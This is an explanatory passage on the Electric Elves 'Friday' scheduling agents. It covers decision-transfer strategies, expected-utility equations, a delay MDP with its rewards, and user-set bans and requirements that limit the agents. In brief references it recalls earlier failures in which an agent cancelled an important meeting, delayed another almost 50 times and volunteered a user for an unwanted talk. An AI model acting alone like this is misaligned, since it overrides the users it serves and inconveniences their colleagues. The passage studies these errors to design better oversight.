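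Friday has to compare whole sequences of actions because the value of each step depends on what comes after it. Asking the user is a good idea only if Friday will take the decision back before people have waited too long. A single five-minute delay may seem minor, but repeated delays add up, as in the meeting that one agent delayed almost 50 times.

### What the agent has to estimate

The agent first needs the expected quality of each decision-maker's choice. This is an average weighted by probability, so a decision-maker who is rarely wrong can still score badly if the rare mistakes are disastrous.

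It also needs the chance that the user will reply by any given time, which depends mostly on where he is and how Friday contacts him.

The wait cost is the harm to the team from still having no decision at time *t*. For a meeting, this is mostly the time wasted by the people in the room, so a large meeting has a higher wait cost than a small one. The wait cost never falls as time passes, and it stops rising at a deadline, after which further delay does no more harm.

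Finally, each D has a value, which is the amount of time it gains, and a one-time penalty for disrupting everyone's schedule. If Friday delays a meeting by 15 minutes just as it is due to start, the wait cost from then on grows as it would have 15 minutes before the meeting, when hardly anybody minds that a colleague's plans are uncertain. The delay doesn't cancel any wait cost that the team has already accumulated.

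### Adding up the costs and benefits

Let *u* be the value of the user's decision and *a* the value of the agent's. Let *p*(*t*) be the probability density of a reply at time *t*, N(*t*) the chance that the user still hasn't replied by then, and W(*t*) the wait cost. The expected utility (EU) of acting at once is

EU(A) = *a* − W(0)

For eA, Friday takes the decision back at time T. It must average over all the moments at which the user might have replied before then, and add the case in which he didn't:

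EU(eA) = ∫(0→T) *p*(*t*) [*u* − W(*t*)] d*t* + N(T) [*a* − W(T)]

For eDeA, Friday makes the change at time Δ. The change buys *v* minutes at a price *c*:

EU(eDeA) = ∫(0→Δ) *p*(*t*) [*u* − W(*t*)] d*t* + ∫(Δ→T) *p*(*t*) [*u* − *c* − W₂(*t*)] d*t* + N(T) [*a* − *c* − W₂(T)]

where W₂(*t*) = W(Δ) + W(*t* − *v*) − W(Δ − *v*). This is the wait cost that the team had paid before the delay, plus whatever has built up since then on the clock that Friday has put back.

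In the running text of their 2002 paper, Scerri and colleagues mistakenly reverse the signs of the last two terms, so that making people wait longer after a delay would appear to help. The version above uses the correct signs, from their list of equations for the different strategies.

### A worked example

In this example, a meeting is due to start now and the user is missing. The user's decision would be worth 10 and Friday's 1. The wait cost after *t* minutes is 0.2 × e^(0.2*t*), which starts at 0.2 and doubles about every three and a half minutes. Like the example in Scerri and colleagues' paper, this one assumes that a reply is equally likely to arrive at any moment. The average reply time is 60 minutes, which is the researchers' estimate for a Palm. The other numbers are illustrative.

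If Friday acts at once, the result is 1 − 0.2, or 0.80.

If Friday asks and waits five minutes, there is an 8 per cent chance of a reply. These replies contribute about 0.77 to the average. In the other 92 per cent of cases, Friday then decides by itself. The wait cost has reached 0.54 by that point, so its decision is worth only 0.46, and these cases contribute 0.42. The total is 1.19, slightly better than acting at once.

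Waiting 20 minutes raises the chance of a reply to 28 per cent, but the penalty for waiting grows to 10.92 by the end. The cases with a reply contribute 2.14 and those without one contribute −7.11. The total is −4.97, far worse than if Friday had not asked.

Suppose Friday asks the user, waits five minutes for a reply, delays the meeting by 15 minutes at a penalty of 1, waits another 15 minutes, and then acts. The user again has 20 minutes to reply, but the wait penalty at the end is only 1.06. Replies in the first five minutes contribute 0.77, later replies contribute 1.69, and the cases without a reply contribute −0.76. The unrounded values add up to 1.71, the best result of the four.

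This strategy does worse than acting immediately in the 72 per cent of cases where the user never answers, leaving Friday with −1.06 instead of 0.80. It still comes out ahead on average because the user's decision is worth so much more when he does reply.

Without a delay, Friday's best option is to ask the user and wait about six and a half minutes for an answer, with a value of 1.22. A delay after five minutes would no longer be worthwhile if its penalty rose to about 1.5.

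### When should the agent take control back?

Scerri and colleagues proved three lemmas that narrow the search for a good strategy. According to Lemma 1, Friday should eventually take a decision back from the user if, at some point, the expected wait cost of leaving it with him any longer exceeds the benefit of having him make it instead of Friday.

In the worked example, the user's decision is worth 9 more than Friday's and takes an hour to arrive on average. Each extra minute of waiting therefore brings an expected gain of 9/60, or 0.15. Friday should wait until the wait cost starts growing faster than this, after about six and a half minutes, and then act.

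If the same user were at his workstation, where replies take five minutes on average, each minute of waiting would bring an expected gain of 1.8, and Friday should wait about 19 minutes. Under this calculation, Friday should wait less time for a person who replies slowly than for one who replies quickly.

Sometimes Friday should wait indefinitely for an answer rather than take the decision back. Suppose the wait cost rose by a steady 0.1 a minute instead of accelerating. An average wait of an hour would cost 6 and bring a gain of 9, so Friday should ask. After half an hour of silence, the expected further wait would still be an hour, so the same calculation would apply and Friday should keep waiting. At 0.2 a minute, the expected cost would be 12, which exceeds the gain, so Friday shouldn't ask.

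When penalties are steady and the chance of a reply is constant, a one-step choice is best, even in a team. This somewhat surprised the researchers, who had blamed one-step choices for much of the trouble with the first version.

With the accelerating cost, though, waiting indefinitely (strategy e) would score about −13,000 in the worked example if the deadline were an hour away. That number is unrealistic, because the people in the room would have given up long before then. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that another rising curve would also have worked, and that they used an exponential one because it made the mathematics simpler. The conclusion that Friday should take control back doesn't depend on such a steep curve, but it does require either costs that accelerate or a chance of reply that falls.

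### When is a delay worth its price?

Under Lemma 2, Friday should add a D to its strategy if the D is expected to reduce wait costs by more than the cost of the D itself. The reduction depends on how quickly the user is likely to reply. Scerri and colleagues found that it is greatest when the chance of a reply is neither very high nor very low. A user who almost always answers within a minute or two doesn't need the extra time, and one who almost never answers won't use it.

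The next table compares five strategies at three average reply times, keeping the other numbers from the worked example. The ten-hour case is invented, and might represent someone on a long flight.

| Strategy | Average reply in 5 minutes | Average reply in 60 minutes | Average reply in 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once: A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Ask for 5 minutes, then act: e(5)A | 6.29 | 1.19 | 0.53 |
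| Ask for 20 minutes, then act: e(20)A | 8.84 | −4.97 | −9.35 |
| Ask for 5, delay by 15, ask for 15 more, then act: e(5)De(15)A | 9.04 | 1.71 | −0.74 |
| Delay by 15 at once, ask for 20, then act: De(20)A | 8.60 | 1.94 | −0.43 |

For the user at his desk, a delay adds little, and Friday should give him a chance to answer before delaying the meeting, since his answer will probably make the delay unnecessary. For the user with the Palm, Friday should delay the meeting immediately, because a reply is unlikely in the five minutes everyone would otherwise spend waiting. An immediate delay would be worth a penalty of up to about 1.7. For the user on the plane, any delay is a waste, and Friday should simply decide.

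### Why is no strategy always the best?

A different strategy is best in each column of the table, although only the average reply time changes. The best strategy also depends on how Friday's decision compares with the user's. If the two were equally good, asking could only waste time, and acting at once would be best in all three columns.

Friday can't use one standard number of delays for every case. Lemma 3 shows that for any number of delays, some combination of wait costs, reply chances and decision qualities makes exactly that number best. In practice, the best number is usually small because each further delay of the same meeting carries a larger penalty. When wait costs accelerate, the first delay also slows their growth, so a second saves less, and a delay after the deadline saves nothing.

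Scerri and colleagues tested how often longer strategies would be useful by generating random situations with 3 to 25 possible decision-makers and finding the best strategy for each. When the harm from waiting grew very slowly, the best strategy was usually to hand the decision to the best decision-maker and wait, but when it grew quickly, it was usually better to give that person a brief chance and then act. In between, the length of the best strategy varied much more. Overall, the best strategy transferred control more than once in 70 per cent of cases and was usually shorter than eight actions.

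The 70 per cent figure depends on how the researchers generated the situations. In every one, the harm from waiting grew at an accelerating rate, and the agent could act instantly but made worse decisions than anybody else. Those conditions favour asking first and taking control back later. The simulation shows that strategies can be useful outside one research group's office, but it can't show how common such situations are in other workplaces.

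Scerri and colleagues used the same equations to work out what the Elves' new software would have to do. Most strategies should end with Friday making the decision, and Friday should never leave a decision with the user indefinitely. Friday would also have to change strategy when its user moved, because a plan that suited a user at his desk could do serious damage once he was in his car.

### How is this different from choosing once whether to ask?

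Earlier researchers had also used expected utility to decide when software should interrupt people. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that helped people schedule appointments from their email. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely they were to want their calendar. It could then do nothing, ask them, or open the calendar and try to fill in an appointment.

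Each option has one value if the user wants help and another if he doesn't. Suppose, on Horvitz's scale from 0 to 1, that opening the calendar is worth 1 if the user wants it and 0 if he doesn't. Doing nothing is worth 0.4 if he wants help and 1 if he doesn't, and asking is worth 0.8 and 0.7. With these invented values, LookOut should do nothing if the probability that he wants help is below 43 per cent, ask if it is between 43 and 78 per cent, and open the calendar if it is higher. When the program runs, it only has to compare the probability with these two thresholds.

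Horvitz's calculation leaves out the time a user takes to answer. Scerri and colleagues point out that this works only when waiting does almost no harm. They reproduced Horvitz's choices in their own model by setting the wait cost to zero, then showed that the best choice could change as the wait cost rose. Horvitz had little reason to include response time because LookOut had one user, who was already at his computer.

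Scerri and colleagues go slightly too far when they say that LookOut didn't address the possibility of getting no timely response. Horvitz explains that if the user ignored a question, the program waited for a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer if it thought the user was likely to want help. Scerri and colleagues count a choice to do nothing as a decision by the agent, so in their notation LookOut's strategy is eA, with A always meaning "do nothing". Doing nothing was safe for LookOut because the user could still open the calendar himself, but when Friday did nothing, people were left waiting in a meeting room.

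Earlier work had also taken some account of the loss caused by delay. In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999) calculated when a computer should interrupt someone about a new email. They multiplied the rate at which a message lost value by the time until the user would have checked his email anyway, and compared the result with the harm of interrupting him. If a message lost 2 units of value a minute and he would otherwise read it in half an hour, an immediate alert would save 60 units, so it would be worth sending if the interruption did less than 60 units of harm.

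Horvitz and colleagues mention that people can miss important meetings because they read a message too late. But their work addressed when to give the user information, and it counted the harm to that user. Friday needed input from the user, and waiting for it inconvenienced other people. The main advance in the Elves' model was to combine this harm to others with a plan for what to do if the user didn't respond.

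Scerri and colleagues also applied the model to an experiment by Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues, who had measured how well a remotely operated robot performed when its operator neglected it. The experiment compared four control systems that gave the robot different amounts of independence. Neglect reduced performance less when the robot was more independent. Scerri and colleagues represented each system as a strategy, from leaving everything to the operator to leaving everything to the robot, and calculated curves with the same general shape as the measured ones. This is only mild support for the model, because they already knew the experimental results and compared only the shapes of the curves.

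### What does the model assume?

The general equations allow decision quality, the probability of a reply and the harm from waiting to follow almost any pattern. To calculate results, Scerri and colleagues made simplifying assumptions, some of which fit the Elves better than others.

They assumed that the quality of each decision stays constant over time. This is reasonable for a fixed preference, such as whether a user wants to give a talk, but less so for whether he will reach a meeting, because Friday keeps receiving new information about where he is. If he is five minutes late and his GPS receiver shows him on a distant motorway, Friday can make a much better decision than it could have half an hour earlier, and the assumption leaves out this reason to wait.

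They also assumed that a reply is equally likely at any moment, however long the user has been silent. They considered this a reasonable approximation for people moving around during the day. But a long silence often means the user hasn't seen the message. In that case the chance of a reply falls as time passes, and Friday should take the decision back earlier than the worked example suggests. The two simplifications have opposite effects, so it's hard to say whether the model makes Friday wait too long or not long enough.

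A more basic limitation is that the model treats each decision in isolation. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that a user who receives many questions at once is less likely to answer any of them promptly. Agents may also affect one another. If one Friday is about to delay a meeting, it might be better for another to wait for that delay than to interrupt its own user.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) address the first of these problems in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*. In their model, several agents work on separate tasks for one person, who is only sometimes available and can answer only one question at a time. An agent that lacks information can ask for it, search for it, or work on other parts of its task. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that treats each task separately is always optimal, because all the other questions must wait while the person answers one.

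Their alternative estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07 per cent of the lowest possible, and 18 to 31 per cent lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. Wang and colleagues no longer assume a single decision, but they still assume that the person is equally likely to be available in every period and that every answer is correct, which is very close to the earlier assumption about replies.

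Friday's model also leaves out whether a decision can be undone. Scerri and colleagues suggest that an agent could make a reversible decision immediately and let the user change it later, which would avoid much of the waiting. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that if today's AI agents used transfer-of-control strategies, they would have to account for reversibility, what the user has permitted them to do, and software tools that don't always do what the agent expects.

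## How was the new reasoning built into the agents?

The equations for comparing strategies assume that the user stays in one place. But users walked to the meeting room, drove away, or replied while Friday was carrying out its plan, so Friday needed to choose the best action again whenever something changed. For this, the researchers used a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model for planning when outcomes are uncertain.

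An MDP has four parts. A *state* describes the situation at one moment. In each state, the agent has a choice of *actions*. Each action can lead to several other states, with a *probability* for each, and brings a *reward*, which is negative if the action does harm. From these four parts, a computer can calculate a *policy*, a table that gives the best action in every state.

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state, not on how the agent got there. The state therefore has to include anything from the past that matters. An MDP whose states left out the number of earlier delays would treat a fiftieth delay just like the first, as the old decision trees had.

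### How a computer fills in the table

The value of a state, V(*s*), is the total reward the agent can expect from that point on if it always chooses the best action:

V(*s*) = max over *a* of [ R(*s*, *a*) + Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) V(*s′*) ]

Here R is the immediate reward for action *a*, and P is the probability that the action leads to state *s′*.

In this invented example, a meeting is due to start at 3:00. At 2:55, Friday has asked its missing user what to do, and he has not replied. The meeting is worth 10 units with him and 4 without him. He has a 40 per cent chance of turning up in each five-minute period. Keeping people waiting in the room does 1 unit of harm in the first five minutes, 3 in the next five, and 5 in the five after that. Moving the start to 3:15 does 3 units of harm, but nobody has to wait in the room, and the meeting begins at 3:15 whether or not he is there.

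| Time | Start without him | Delay until 3:15 | Wait five minutes | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3:00 | 4 | 5.7 | 5.9 | Wait |
| 3:05 | 4 | 4.8 | 3.4 | Delay |
| 3:10 | 4 | 3.4 | 1.4 | Start without him |

The computer works from the bottom row up. At 3:10, the best action is to start without the user, so that state is worth 4. If Friday waits at 3:05, it loses 3, has a 40 per cent chance of gaining 10, and otherwise ends up in the 3:10 state. Waiting is therefore worth −3 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4, or 3.4. A delay at 3:05 gives the user ten more minutes to arrive and is worth 4.8, so Friday should delay. At 3:00, waiting is worth −1 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4.8, or about 5.9, slightly more than an immediate delay.

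Waiting is the best choice at 3:00 only because Friday can still delay the meeting at 3:05. If Friday had to start the meeting without the user at 3:05, waiting would be worth 5.4, and Friday should delay the meeting at 3:00 instead.

Friday's own table was much larger, and some of its actions moved the clock back. The researchers filled it in by value iteration. This method starts by setting each state's value to its immediate reward, then recalculates it from the values of the states that can follow, and repeats the recalculation until the values settle.

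### What did Friday's table contain?

Scerri and colleagues call the version for meetings the *delay MDP*, and Friday could apply it to any meeting on its user's calendar. Each state records who has control of the decision, any reply from the user, the meeting's status, its original start time, the time relative to its current start, and the user's location. Each state must also record how many times Friday has rescheduled the meeting, because the penalty for another delay depends on that number.

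In the general design, Friday tracks three times. A meeting might have an original start time of 3:00, an announced start time of 3:15, and an estimated user arrival time of 3:30. Friday could not directly observe when its user would arrive, so the delay MDP used his location instead. A user who is away from the department shortly before a meeting will probably be late, if he comes at all.

Friday could ask the user, wait, delay the meeting by one of several intervals, cancel it, or announce that the user would or would not attend. Waiting can make sense even before Friday has asked anything, because users can judge much better whether they will be on time when the meeting is close. A question sent hours ahead may interrupt them for a poor answer.

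The MDP includes the chance that the user will reply in any given minute, which an exponential model based on the researchers' average reply times puts at about 18 per cent at a workstation but less than 2 per cent by Palm. It also includes the chance that the user will move during each interval, for example from his office to the meeting room. A delay takes effect immediately, so the user has no time to reply.

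Each meeting had about 2,800 states, mostly because the researchers divided time very finely. Value iteration calculates an action for every state, including ones that have never occurred, so Friday could handle an unusual meeting without past examples, whereas C4.5 had to generalise from the few combinations of attributes it had seen. But the researchers had to supply the probabilities and rewards.

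### What did the reward count?

The reward puts the interests of the user and his colleagues on one scale. For the delay MDP, it comes to

R = (value of the user's reply, if there is one) − λ₁f₁ − λ₂f₂ + λ₃f₃ − λ₄f₄

Each f measures one kind of benefit or harm, and each λ is a weight that sets how much it counts. (Scerri and colleagues print the last term with a plus sign, but they describe it as a cost.)

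The price of rescheduling is f₁. If N is the number of times the meeting has moved and α is the meeting itself, then

f₁ = g(N, α) if N is less than 4, and ∞ otherwise.

The function g depends on the number of people attending, the length of the delay, and how far off the original start is. The infinite penalty prevents Friday from rescheduling the same meeting a fourth time.

The cost of colleagues' waiting is f₂:

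f₂ = h(*late*, α) if *late* is greater than 0, and 0 otherwise.

*Late* is the gap between the scheduled start and the user's arrival, which the MDP estimates from his location and a model of his behaviour. The general design has separate penalties for leaving the team without a decision and for giving it a wrong idea of what the user will do. The researchers merged the two for meetings because both problems leave people waiting in a room.

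The value of the meeting, f₃, is r_α + r_user if the user attends, r_α if the meeting goes ahead without him, and 0 if it doesn't take place. This lets Friday distinguish a seminar, which keeps most of its value when one listener is missing, from a two-person conversation, which has no value if either person is absent.

The term f₄ is the penalty for interrupting the user. It equals q(*e*) when Friday asks for a decision, where *e* is the person it asks, and 0 for every other action. The penalty depends on the device, and is higher for a message to a mobile phone than for a dialog box shown to someone already at his computer.

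In the version the group used, the weight on rescheduling was 2, the weight on colleagues' waiting was 1, and the value of the meeting without the user was 0.25. The effect of these weights also depended on the sizes of g and h, which Scerri and colleagues don't give, so a delay wasn't necessarily twice as bad as keeping people waiting. They did test how much varying the weights changed Friday's behaviour.

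If the 0.25 applied to every meeting, the MDP would have been less able to distinguish a seminar from a conversation. Any difference would have had to come from g and h, which count the people affected.

### One policy, minute by minute

Chalupsky and colleagues describe a policy that the MDP produced for rescheduling meetings. For a meeting at 3:00, it works like this.

At 2:55, the user has not arrived, and the table's entry for that state is "ask". Friday sends him a message or opens a dialog box. At 3:00, he is still absent and hasn't replied. The entry is now "wait", so Friday leaves the decision with him while the others gather. At 3:05, he still hasn't arrived or replied, and the entry is "delay by 15 minutes". Friday delays the meeting without asking him, and the other Fridays tell their users that it will start at 3:15.

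Under the old time-out, Friday's first independent action could be to cancel the meeting. Here, its first action is fairly mild and leaves the main question open, so the user can still reply or walk in.

After the delay, the meeting is ten minutes away again. The new state records that the meeting has already moved once, and another delay would carry a larger penalty, so Friday doesn't start over. If the user replies at any point, Friday follows his instructions. If he gets into his car, his location changes, and Friday looks up the new state in the table, which may give a different action. One policy therefore combines many strategies, and which one Friday follows depends on what the user does.

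Other policies involved more rescheduling. Scerri and colleagues list the strategies the MDP produced for users who stayed where they were. If the user had an active part in a small meeting and was in his office, Friday would delay the meeting twice, ask him, delay it once more, and then decide by itself. If he was already at the meeting place, Friday would just ask and then decide. Apart from the opening delays, these strategies almost exactly matched those that were best according to the equations.

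Scerri and colleagues explain that the opening delays gave time to reduce uncertainty, a factor their simpler equations leave out. But the MDP also chose two opening delays for large meetings in which the user was only a passive participant, unless he was already at the meeting place. These delays seem hard to justify, because many people would have to change their plans twice for someone whose presence made little difference. The weight on rescheduling may have been too low for such meetings, or the value assigned to the user's attendance too high.

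### How does the design address each failure?

Scerri and colleagues match the parts of the new design to the four errors of the old version. They address the cancellation of Tambe's meeting with the director by pointing to the large penalty for a wrong cancellation in the new design. Because of this penalty, asking the user before considering cancelling has a higher expected utility for Friday than cancelling at once.

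The reward has no separate term for wrong cancellations, so the penalty must come from the other terms. A cancelled meeting has a value of 0, so if the user would have attended, the team loses both r_α and r_user. Cancelling also changes the team's arrangements, so f₁ probably penalises it too. But it is not forbidden, as a fourth rescheduling is, so Friday could still cancel a meeting with the director if Tambe didn't answer and cancelling had the highest expected reward.

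The reward helps protect the group's research meeting from being cancelled, though Scerri and colleagues don't mention this. If Friday announces that Pynadath won't be there, the meeting keeps the value r_α. If Friday cancels, it keeps nothing. In terms of the meeting's value, cancelling is therefore never better than announcing his absence, however sure Friday is that he isn't coming. This may be why Scerri and colleagues, when they count the actions in their policies, list questions, delays and the two kinds of announcement but no cancellations. The protection is much weaker for a two-person meeting, because announcing that one person won't attend has the same effect as cancelling.

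The researchers' own explanation for the research meeting is that Friday can delay it when Friday's judgement is poor and a mistake would do a lot of harm. The delay gives the user longer to reply and Friday longer to find out where the user is, so Friday no longer has to make a risky decision just because five minutes have passed.

Two features prevent a repeat of the meeting that moved almost 50 times. Each successive delay of the same meeting carries a larger penalty, and the MDP compares whole sequences of actions, so it can find that one long delay is better than several short ones. Suppose that the user is going to be 15 minutes late and that three successive five-minute delays carry penalties of 1, 3 and 6. Their total penalty is 10, while a single 15-minute delay has a penalty of only 2, even if its extra length has doubled the penalty from 1.

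The ban on a fourth rescheduling works even if the researchers chose the penalties badly. After three changes, Friday has to ask, wait, or announce whether its user is coming. With delays of 15 minutes, it could postpone a meeting by at most 45 minutes, compared with about four hours under the old version. Like the time-out, the ban is a fixed rule, but it is safer because it prevents Friday from acting instead of forcing it to act.

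The remedy for the talk that Tambe didn't want to give is the hardest to check. Chalupsky and colleagues say the group also built an MDP for volunteering a user as a presenter, but Scerri and colleagues omit it for brevity and say only that the decision is similar to the others. They group Tambe's talk with the research meeting as errors that Friday avoids by buying more time. When bidding for a presentation, Friday could do this simply by choosing "wait" while the auction is still open, since waiting a day for Tambe's answer would inconvenience hardly anyone.

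### How did three lines of code replace the auction's MDP?

The researchers also built an MDP for deciding when to close the auction for a presenter. The auctioneer agent could not delay the research meeting. It could only close the auction and name a winner, or keep waiting for more bids or for the team leader to choose.

The state recorded how good the best bid was and how far ahead of the next best. If everybody had bid and one bid stood out, the agent could choose the winner with confidence. Most of the reward came from getting a willing presenter with enough time to prepare a good talk.

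This MDP worked, but it was unnecessary. The research meetings were all alike, so waiting did the same harm each time. Individual users were unpredictable, but their differences tended to cancel out across the group, so the bids arrived in much the same pattern. The researchers had built an MDP because the one for meetings had worked well. They then realised that, by their own equations, one fixed strategy is enough when conditions hardly change.

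The researchers replaced the general MDP code with three lines that implemented the strategy eA, in which the agent leaves the decision to the team leader for a certain time and then makes it itself. They checked the replacement by using log files from three auctions in the summer of 2000 to compare when each method would have closed the bidding.

| Auction | Bids received | Time left when the MDP closed it | Time left when eA would have closed it |
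|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | 9 | 25% | 26% |
| 27 July | 7 | 14% | 20% |
| 3 August | 8 | 29% | 23% |

The largest difference, six percentage points, is just under six hours in a four-day auction. That matters little to a presenter who still has most of a day to prepare. The times differ because the MDP responded more closely to each new bid.

Three auctions are too few to show that the short version would always be good enough. It might do badly if the group grew or a meeting needed a speaker at much shorter notice. But the result supports the researchers' explanation of why the meeting decisions needed an MDP. The auction and meeting decisions involved the same people and the same kind of uncertainty, but for meetings, the user's location and the harm done by waiting changed from case to case.

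### What did the designers set or assume?

A policy is optimal only for the probabilities and rewards used to compute it, and the designers supplied most of these. They estimated how quickly people replied, chose the weights, and decided what a meeting was worth. Chalupsky and colleagues say the system could learn some of the probabilities, such as the chance that a user would arrive on time, and that they planned to add more learning so that each Friday would fit its user better.

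In the redesign, the group gave up much of the adaptation to individual users that it had originally wanted from learning. The decision trees had adapted to each user but did not account for the harm that a decision could do to other people. The MDP included that harm, but it used general estimates for things that differ from person to person, such as how much somebody minds an interruption.

The most important assumption is that a user who replies is always right. If he tells Friday to delay the meeting by 15 minutes, the MDP assumes that he will be there 15 minutes later, though somebody stuck in traffic can easily be wrong about this. The assumption also means that the plan ends when he replies. The MDP makes no provision for a user who asked for 15 minutes and is still missing after 20, so Friday would presumably have had to treat the meeting as a new problem.

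Assuming that replies are always right overstates the value of asking. In the earlier example of a user with a Palm, the user's decision was worth 10 and Friday's was worth 1. If Friday couldn't delay the meeting, its best plan was to wait about six and a half minutes for an answer. But if one reply in five is wrong, and a wrong reply is worth −10, the average reply is worth only 6, and Friday should wait less than four minutes.

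The assumption that the user is right is fairly reasonable when the question is whether he will attend a meeting, since he nearly always knows more about his plans than Friday does. It is less safe in other kinds of work. Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008), in *RIAACT*, report that human advice sometimes made a team of agents perform worse in simulated disaster responses. They conclude that agents should neither accept nor reject it blindly. An MDP could allow for this by giving replies a lower value when the user is likely to be wrong, but somebody would have to estimate how often that happens.

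Scerri and colleagues recognised that users might know better than the designers how good their own decisions were and how soon they would reply. Few people could express that knowledge as probabilities and rewards, and Friday might need very many decisions to learn it, so the researchers let users set limits on what their agents could do.

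## How could users limit or overrule their agents?

Users could step in when a decision came up, or they could set rules in advance that Friday had to obey.

### Stepping in at the time

Users could overrule or limit their agents most directly through the dialog box on their workstations. They could choose one of its options when Friday prompted them, or request a delay themselves if they needed more time to get to a meeting. Away from their desks, they could use a Palm or mobile phone to delay a meeting, volunteer for a presentation or order a meal.

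The auction monitor let a person intervene before the auctioneer agent named a presenter. People did this in exceptional cases, such as when the group had a first-time visitor.

In their March 2000 paper, Scerri and colleagues had already separated control over one agent from control over the whole team. Someone who wants to close a long gap in a visitor's schedule, for instance, shouldn't have to adjust every agent involved. The researchers therefore extended TOPI, the program in which developers wrote the team's plans, so that a user could give a role to a different agent while a plan was running. TOPI inferred what the agents were doing from the messages they already sent each other, and showed how a failure would affect the rest of the plan. Each warning included a picture of an animal, sized to show how serious the problem was.

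These tools worked only when somebody was watching or could be reached. But Friday mostly acted alone when its user wasn't watching and couldn't be reached, so a user who wanted a say in those cases had to give instructions beforehand.

### Rules set in advance

The first version's confirmation check-box offered something similar, but ticking it only added one example to a decision tree, and the five-minute time-out could override the result.

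Once the Elves were in daily use, the researchers found that users sometimes wanted to be certain that a decision would come to them. In *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) argued that people want safety guarantees that may go beyond an agent's judgment about when to ask. They introduced four kinds of constraint, and the group built a tool for entering them. A user described a situation by comparing its features, such as the meeting time or the user's location, with set values. Users didn't have to estimate probabilities or rewards.

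| Kind of constraint | What Friday's policy must ensure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden state | Friday has no chance of ever reaching the state | The meeting starts at noon |
| Forbidden action | Friday has no chance of reaching the state and taking the action there | Anything except "ask" when the user is in his office at meeting time |
| Required state | Friday is certain to reach the state eventually | Colleagues know whether the user is coming |
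| Required action | Friday is certain to reach the state and take the action there | Friday asks the user at least once |

The ban on noon meetings is real, the office rule is the researchers' own example, and the other two are invented. Scerri and colleagues report that some users stopped their agents from rescheduling meetings into lunchtime by forbidding any state in which the meeting time was 12 p.m. This removed every delay that would have moved a meeting to noon. Some users also forbade their agents to act alone in certain situations. For example, a user who knew he would always make the decision himself when in his office at meeting time might forbid every action except asking him.

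To make Friday ask them what to do, users had to forbid every action except "ask". One constraint did this five minutes before a meeting, but only if Friday had already told the other participants something about the user's attendance. The user presumably wanted to be consulted before Friday told the others anything different.

Scerri and colleagues mention an earlier scheduling system, by Cesta, Collia and D'Aloisi, that also gave users powerful tools to constrain and monitor their agents. Where the user's rules left it a choice, Friday still reasoned about when to hand over a decision, which the earlier agents didn't do.

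### How a ban spreads backwards

To keep out of a forbidden state, Friday also has to avoid any action that might lead there. In this invented example, the user is missing from a meeting, and Friday can either delay it by 15 minutes or announce that he isn't coming. There are three states:

- **A:** The meeting is due at 11:30, and Friday has told the others nothing.
- **B:** Friday has moved the meeting to 11:45, and the user is still missing.
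- **C:** Friday has moved the meeting to noon.

The user has forbidden C because he wants his lunch. He has also forbidden Friday to announce his absence after it has told his colleagues to expect a delay, because he doesn't want to mislead them.

In B, another delay would lead to C, and announcing his absence would break the other rule. Friday has no permitted action left, so B becomes a forbidden state too.

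In A, a delay has a 70 per cent chance of working, which means the user arrives by 11:45. Otherwise, it leads to B. The ban therefore also rules out the delay in A, and would do so even if the chance of reaching B were only 1 per cent, so Friday has to announce at 11:30 that its user isn't coming.

Suppose the meeting is worth 10 units with the user and 4 without him, and a delay does 1 unit of harm. Without the rules, delaying in A would be worth −1 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4, or 7.2. With them, the best Friday can do is 4. Each rule is reasonable, but together they make Friday let the meeting go ahead without a user who would probably have arrived. The real Friday could also have asked him, so the rules would have been less likely to force this outcome.

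### Which rule comes first?

Ordinary value iteration keeps one number for each state, its expected reward. The researchers' extended version keeps three values, ⟨F, N, U⟩. F is true if Friday might break a ban from that state onwards. N is the set of requirements Friday is certain to meet, and U is the expected reward.

To evaluate an action, the computer works out each value separately:

- F is true if the user has forbidden the current state or the action, or if F is true in *any* state to which the action might lead.
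- N contains the requirements that Friday meets immediately, plus those it is certain to meet from *every* state to which the action might lead.
- U is the immediate reward plus the average value of the states that might follow, as before.

Friday ranks actions that cannot break a ban above those that might. Among the former, it ranks actions that meet more of the requirements higher, and it uses expected reward only to break ties. For example, it would choose an action that has an expected reward of 5 and satisfies every rule over one that has a reward of 7 but misses a requirement, or one that has a reward of 9 but might break a ban.

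Because reward comes last, the computer can first delete all the options the constraints exclude, then run ordinary value iteration on the rest.

If a ban conflicts with a requirement, Friday follows the ban. Friday can detect the conflict from the calculated values and notify the user. The designers could reverse the order so that requirements take priority.

The published ordering does not rank some pairs of actions. For example, if two actions each guarantee only one requirement, and those requirements differ, neither action's set of guaranteed requirements contains the other's.

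A more serious problem is that F is only true or false, so it doesn't show how likely an action is to break a ban. Scerri and colleagues also treat all violations as equally bad. If every available action might break a ban, a 1 per cent risk counts the same as a certainty, and Friday could choose the certain violation because it has a higher expected reward.

This could have happened with the lunchtime rule. The group held lunch meetings, and a meeting already scheduled for noon would have started in a forbidden state. F would then have been true for every action in that state, so the user's other bans would have had no effect there. He could have avoided this by limiting the rule to meetings originally scheduled for another time, but only if he had foreseen the problem.

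### What does the proof guarantee?

Scerri and colleagues proved that an agent following the policy has zero probability of breaking a ban if F is false in the starting state. If F is true there, the agent has some chance of breaking one.

The proof sorts states by the smallest number of steps in which a violation could occur. A state that violates a ban is at distance 0, a state that could lead there in one step is at distance 1, and so on. The algorithm marks the states at distance 0 as soon as it applies the constraints. If it has marked every state at one distance, it also marks every state at the next, because each of those can lead to a marked state. It never marks a state from which no violation is possible, since none of the states that follow can be marked either.

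The researchers sketched a similar proof that an agent is certain to meet all its requirements if N contains them all. The algorithm is stricter than it needs to be when a policy can loop. Suppose Friday keeps returning to the same state and asking again, with an 18 per cent chance of a reply each time. It has a 100 per cent chance of eventually getting a reply, but no fixed number of attempts guarantees one. The researchers chose to count this as a failure to meet the requirement.

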